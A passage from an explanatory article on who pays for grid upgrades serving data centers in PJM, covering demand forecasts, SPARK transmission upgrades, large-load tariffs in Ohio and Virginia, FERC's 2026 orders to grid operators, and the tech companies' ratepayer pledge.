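PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. That forecast appears in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which concerns connecting very large customers to PJM's grid. PJM has since lowered its forecast for 2030 by just under 1 gigawatt.

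Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers will use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent, according to the Department of Energy's web page *Powering America's AI Future*. If the country uses about 4.5 trillion kilowatt-hours that year, 11.8 percent would be an average of around 60 gigawatts. Data centers used about 20 gigawatts in 2024, so the increase would be around 40 gigawatts, or roughly 30 to 60 across the projected range.

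SPARK's 23 gigawatts are transfer capability, not generation, so subtracting them from that increase would be a mistake, even though they equal more than half of it.

The total may also count the same extra power more than once if a data center's supply travels over several upgraded lines in a row. A data center next to a power plant with spare output might not need any of those lines.

Timing and weather worsen the mismatch. Many of SPARK's new wires may not be ready until 2030 or 2031, after some of the forecast data centers have opened. Data centers also run around the clock, but dynamic line rating adds less capacity on hot, still days.

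PJM also has too few power plants, and its capacity auction for 2027–28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its target, according to Power for Tomorrow, an advocacy group. More transfer capability eases that shortage only if a neighboring area has spare power at the same time.

Local comparisons are more useful than national ones, although they have the same limits. AES Ohio, the utility serving the Dayton area, told FERC that it expected more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, nearly tripling its peak. Ohio expects its SPARK upgrades to add 5.8 gigawatts of capacity across the state. One utility's new demand could therefore exceed the capacity added by all of Ohio's upgrades, even if every upgrade were in the right place.

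These demand forecasts could be much too high. Commonwealth Edison, which serves northern Illinois, recently told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra large-customer demand by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had predicted a year earlier. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy power, told FERC that developers submit several requests to compare prices and connection dates. Some of those requests are for data centers they will never build.

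### The program invited data centers

One of SPARK's purposes is to serve data centers. Its Grid Innovation track favors projects that help connect very large customers, and the Department of Energy gave priority in that track to new approaches that others could copy.

The department's two aims, serving new demand and lowering bills, compete for the same capacity. If a household's supplier uses 150 megawatts of new capacity to replace power from an expensive plant, a data center cannot use that capacity at the same time. A line that fills up with data center demand could therefore count as a success for the program without lowering anyone's bill.

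Whether households still benefit depends on how regulators divide the cost of serving data centers, and on how much demand actually arrives.

### PPL's fivefold forecast

PPL's territory in eastern and central Pennsylvania is a good test because it has both a SPARK project and rapid growth. PPL told Levy and Daly that peak demand could rise fivefold by 2032. That figure includes data centers still in advanced planning, as well as the eight already open or under construction.

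PPL's peak is now roughly 7 to 8 gigawatts, so a fivefold rise would add about 30 gigawatts, more than SPARK's expected gain for the whole country. At the program's average cost of $228 million per gigawatt, PPL's $143 million project would add around 0.6 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the possible increase.

Even the first eight data centers could use more than that. If they averaged 300 megawatts each, they would need 2.4 gigawatts. The project could still relieve one crowded line, but it could not offset growth on that scale across PPL's network.

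The full 30 gigawatts seems unlikely by 2032, because it matches PJM's forecast for data centers across its entire region between 2024 and 2030, and PPL is only one of many utilities there. The figure is probably closer to what developers have asked for than to what they will build.

If PPL prepared its network for 30 gigawatts of demand and only 10 arrived, someone would have to pay for the unused equipment. If demand instead reached 30 gigawatts after PPL had prepared for only 10, the lines would fill and prices would rise. Large-load tariffs and FERC's proposed rules mainly deal with the risk of unused equipment.

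### How large-load tariffs work

Under a large-load tariff, a data center must commit money before a utility builds for it. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on its network to serve a data center that requested 200 megawatts. At the 12 percent annual cost used earlier, the work adds $12 million a year to the utility's costs, or $60,000 per megawatt.

If the data center uses only 80 megawatts and pays only for that, it contributes $4.8 million a year and other customers must cover the remaining $7.2 million. With a minimum payment set at 85 percent of the capacity it requested, the data center contributes at least $10.2 million however little it uses, and other customers cover at most $1.8 million.

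In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved this kind of tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and other parts of the state. It applies to new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, over a contract of up to 12 years that includes four years to build up their demand. They also have to prove they can afford the commitment and pay an exit fee if they cancel.

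Virginia approved a newer version for Dominion Energy in November 2025, to take effect in January 2027. Very large customers will sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity. Dominion owns power plants, and without the generation minimum, its other customers could pay for plants built for data centers. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own plants, so its tariff covers only the wires.

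Exit fees and collateral protect other customers if a data center closes early or its owner goes bankrupt. Collateral is money or a financial guarantee that the utility can claim if the data center doesn't pay. Without it, the utility could recover very little of the minimum payment an insolvent developer owes.

These protections end when the contract does. Customers normally repay the cost of a transmission line over about 40 years. If the data center left at the end of a 12-year contract, about $70 million of the $100 million would remain unpaid, and other customers would have to pay it unless somebody else needed the line.

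A tariff can also discourage speculative requests. After Ohio approved AEP Ohio's tariff, the utility reported that data center requests in its territory had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Fewer speculative requests could help households beyond Ohio, because PJM buys capacity based on its demand forecast. If utilities remove projects from that forecast that developers were never likely to build, PJM may be able to buy less.

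But a state tariff can't protect customers in other states. Kansas regulators told FERC that their tariff, which requires minimum payments toward transmission, protects local retail customers. It can't protect them when a regional operator plans lines for data centers that never open, because existing customers across the region then share the cost.

### What FERC proposed in June

On 18 June 2026, FERC told the six regional grid operators it regulates to either justify their rules for connecting very large customers or propose new rules. In a presentation that month, FERC (2026) said the orders would affect 200 million Americans in more than 30 states. The orders do not cover most of Texas or the utilities outside regional markets in the Southeast and West.

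In its PJM order, FERC preliminarily found that the grid operator's current rules appear "unjust and unreasonable," the legal test for changing them. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that connects at high voltage and has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. A separate case covers data centers that share a connection with a power plant.

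FERC's main proposal for protecting other customers is a standard cost recovery agreement. The company that buys transmission for the data center, usually a utility or electricity supplier, would provide collateral and promise a minimum payment, which it would owe even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. FERC proposed basing the amount on the megawatts requested.

The obligation would fall on the utility or supplier, not directly on the data center. FERC expects state regulators to decide whether the data center or other retail customers ultimately pay. It said in a fact sheet that states remain responsible for preventing unfair cost shifts among retail customers.

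FERC also proposed that PJM publish the cost of each local network upgrade needed for large customers. State regulators had complained that they could not tell which costs came from data centers. The head of Iowa's utility board told FERC that states can't charge a cost to the right customer unless they can see what caused it.

Consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order didn't go far enough because it failed to settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They have a point, because the proposed minimum matters when a data center uses less than it requested. A data center that uses everything it requested would normally pay the ordinary transmission rate, whatever its upgrades cost.

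Suppose a utility's existing customers use 7,000 megawatts at peak and pay $420 million a year for transmission, or $60,000 per megawatt. A 200-megawatt data center joins them, and everyone pays the same new rate.

| Cost of upgrades for the data center | Added cost per year | Data center pays per year | Effect on other customers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $6 million | $11.8 million | pay $5.8 million less |
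| $100 million | $12 million | $12.0 million | no change |
| $300 million | $36 million | $12.7 million | pay $23.3 million more |

Putting new wires or sensors on an existing line, instead of building a new one, could move a project from the table's last row to its first.

FERC has proposed making PJM consider these technologies in every study for a large customer. If the utility chose a conventional upgrade, the study would have to explain why the alternatives wouldn't work, or wouldn't be cheaper or faster. That could bring the benefits of SPARK's technologies to lines that receive no grant.

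FirstEnergy, a utility company based in Ohio, wanted a stricter rule. *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay* (Howland, 2026) reported that the company had asked FERC to borrow a method of dividing costs from gas pipelines. Pipelines often charge new customers the full cost of an expansion that would otherwise raise existing customers' rates. Under a rule like that, the data center in the last row would pay all $36 million.

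### Data centers that can cut back

FERC also proposed new kinds of service for data centers that agree to limit their electricity use when the grid is under strain. A data center could connect sooner if it accepted interruptions until the utility finished its upgrades. It could also permanently reserve less transmission capacity than it would need to run everything at once.

This could preserve much of an upgrade's value for households. In the example with areas A and B, the data center would cut its use by 150 megawatts whenever the line was full, and B could leave its $90 plant off. Most congestion costs fall in about 440 hours a year, so a data center that cut back in those hours could run normally for the other 95 percent of the year.

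The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already has such a service. FERC approved it on 5 June. A large customer can use it for up to seven years while waiting for enough power plants or network upgrades. The time limit encourages the customer to help solve the shortage.

Flexibility only helps if the data center reliably cuts its use of grid power, by shifting computing work elsewhere or running its own generators or batteries. FERC would therefore require equipment that keeps the data center within its approved limit.

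### Where the proposals stand

The June orders have not changed any data center's payments. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, a law firm summary, explains that they did not change existing rules or dictate new ones. The orders are also meant to leave existing deals alone and allow time to finish those close to completion. The data centers already under construction in PPL's territory may therefore never be subject to any rules that result.

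The operators originally had until mid-August to respond. They filed proposals on 16 November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer information about costs, and rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

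Five grid operators have sent FERC different plans for changing their rules on connecting large electricity users (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Other parties have 30 days, until mid-December, to respond. FERC must then decide whether to accept the proposals or impose its own.

Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). He called this "a statement of duty" rather than a threat. But even under a strict final rule, the states would decide how to divide costs between households and data centers.

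### Does the technology companies' pledge bind anyone?

The technology companies' White House pledge, formally called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, goes further than FERC's proposals. The Department of Energy lists five commitments:

- build, bring or buy new power supplies
- pay for all the new power delivery equipment they require
- negotiate separate rates
- invest in local jobs and training
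- work with grid operators to improve reliability

The department says the pledge "requires" companies to do these things, but mentions no penalty for companies that don't. The pledge is voluntary, and some industry experts doubt it will protect homeowners, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. Federal regulators hope their new rules will provide the information needed to enforce the pledge.

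For now, a company's promise becomes enforceable mainly when it signs a contract or takes service under a tariff. Several utilities in PJM, including Commonwealth Edison and PECO, have filed agreements in which large customers guarantee payments towards transmission. AES Ohio promised to subtract Amazon's payments from the transmission costs it recovers from other customers.

A company can support the pledge and still oppose specific charges, as a dispute in Wisconsin shows. Microsoft told FERC it was "fully committed" to paying for the infrastructure its data centers need, Utility Dive reports, but it objected to a minimum charge and an early termination fee proposed by the transmission company ATC. It said large customers could pay twice and the fee would give ATC an unjustified windfall.

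Microsoft also argued that ATC's agreement had no mechanism to keep the local utility's retail customers from paying for the same equipment. If that is right, households also have reason to want the agreement changed. But they have less reason to support a lower exit fee, because they might have to cover any costs Microsoft left unpaid. Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge to help the parties agree.

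### Whether the rules protect households

Household bills could rise even if every company paid for the lines it needed. The table compares what the rules and the pledge would do about each kind of cost.

| Cost to households | Large-load tariffs | FERC's proposed agreement | Companies' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local lines and substations | Data centers pay a minimum for the length of the contract | Suppliers pay a minimum if data centers use less than planned | Companies promise to pay |
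| Regional lines | Little protection for customers of other utilities | Minimum payments help, but existing rules for sharing costs remain | Companies promise to pay for what they require |
| Higher wholesale prices | No direct protection | No direct protection | Helps if new supply arrives in time and in the right place |
| Higher capacity prices | May discourage speculative demand | May discourage speculative demand | Helps if the new supply can count as capacity |

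Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's part of PJM had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. At an annual charge of 12 percent, that investment costs about $1.4 billion a year. Spread evenly across PJM, with businesses paying their share, it would add about $20 a year to an average household's bill.

The capacity cost is larger. Even the lowest estimate of what data centers add through PJM's latest capacity auction is about $85 a year per household. Making data centers pay for all $12 billion of those lines would save households only about a quarter of that.

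The pledge to supply new power could do more. If the 150-megawatt data center in area B opened with 150 megawatts of cheap new generation beside it, the upgraded line could keep replacing power from B's expensive plants. To also avoid raising the capacity requirement, the company would need to supply about 173 megawatts that PJM could count on at peak demand.

A contract with an existing plant would not have the same effect, because the plant's previous buyers would then need power from elsewhere. A new plant in area A would help only if the line had room to carry its output. A promise to add supply later would not prevent a shortage in the meantime.

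A large project in southern Ohio might meet the test. The Department of Energy is working with SoftBank and AEP Ohio on 10 gigawatts of new generation for a data center complex at the department's Portsmouth site. The complex may put little pressure on PJM's supply if the plants are ready when the computers are, but it could have a very large effect on prices if the computers come first.

To tie demand more closely to new supply, PJM proposed cutting power to large customers that had not brought matching generation. This might have reduced the capacity everyone else had to pay for. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

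The Department of Energy has also pressed PJM to protect other customers from the cost of new generation. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the department said PJM should be able to track whether data center projects open, shrink or get canceled. PJM could then charge the right customers for plants built on their behalf. Tracking would not lower prices already set at auction, but it could keep households from paying for demand that never arrives.

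### How regulators and companies respond

FERC chairman Laura Swett defended the June orders as a way to protect customers while respecting the states. According to E&E News' *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*, she said "each market must show that it has adequate safeguards against cost shifting" or create them. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly likewise said in a Department of Energy statement that the changes would prevent unfair cost shifts onto existing customers.

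Both replies concern who pays for the grid, not the higher market prices that all buyers pay when power is scarce.

American Electric Power (AEP Ohio's parent company) and the organization representing PJM's state regulators warned FERC that prices could rise if data centers connected faster than new power plants. FERC responded by proposing a faster process for plants built close to large customers and a report from each grid operator on how it would secure enough generation.

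Companies that buy large amounts of power worry that PJM's proposed joint review would make the shortage worse. In an opinion article, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argued that the review would slow both new plants and new customers. The association's members have an obvious interest in connecting quickly, but households would lose too if the review delayed power plants more than it delayed data centers.
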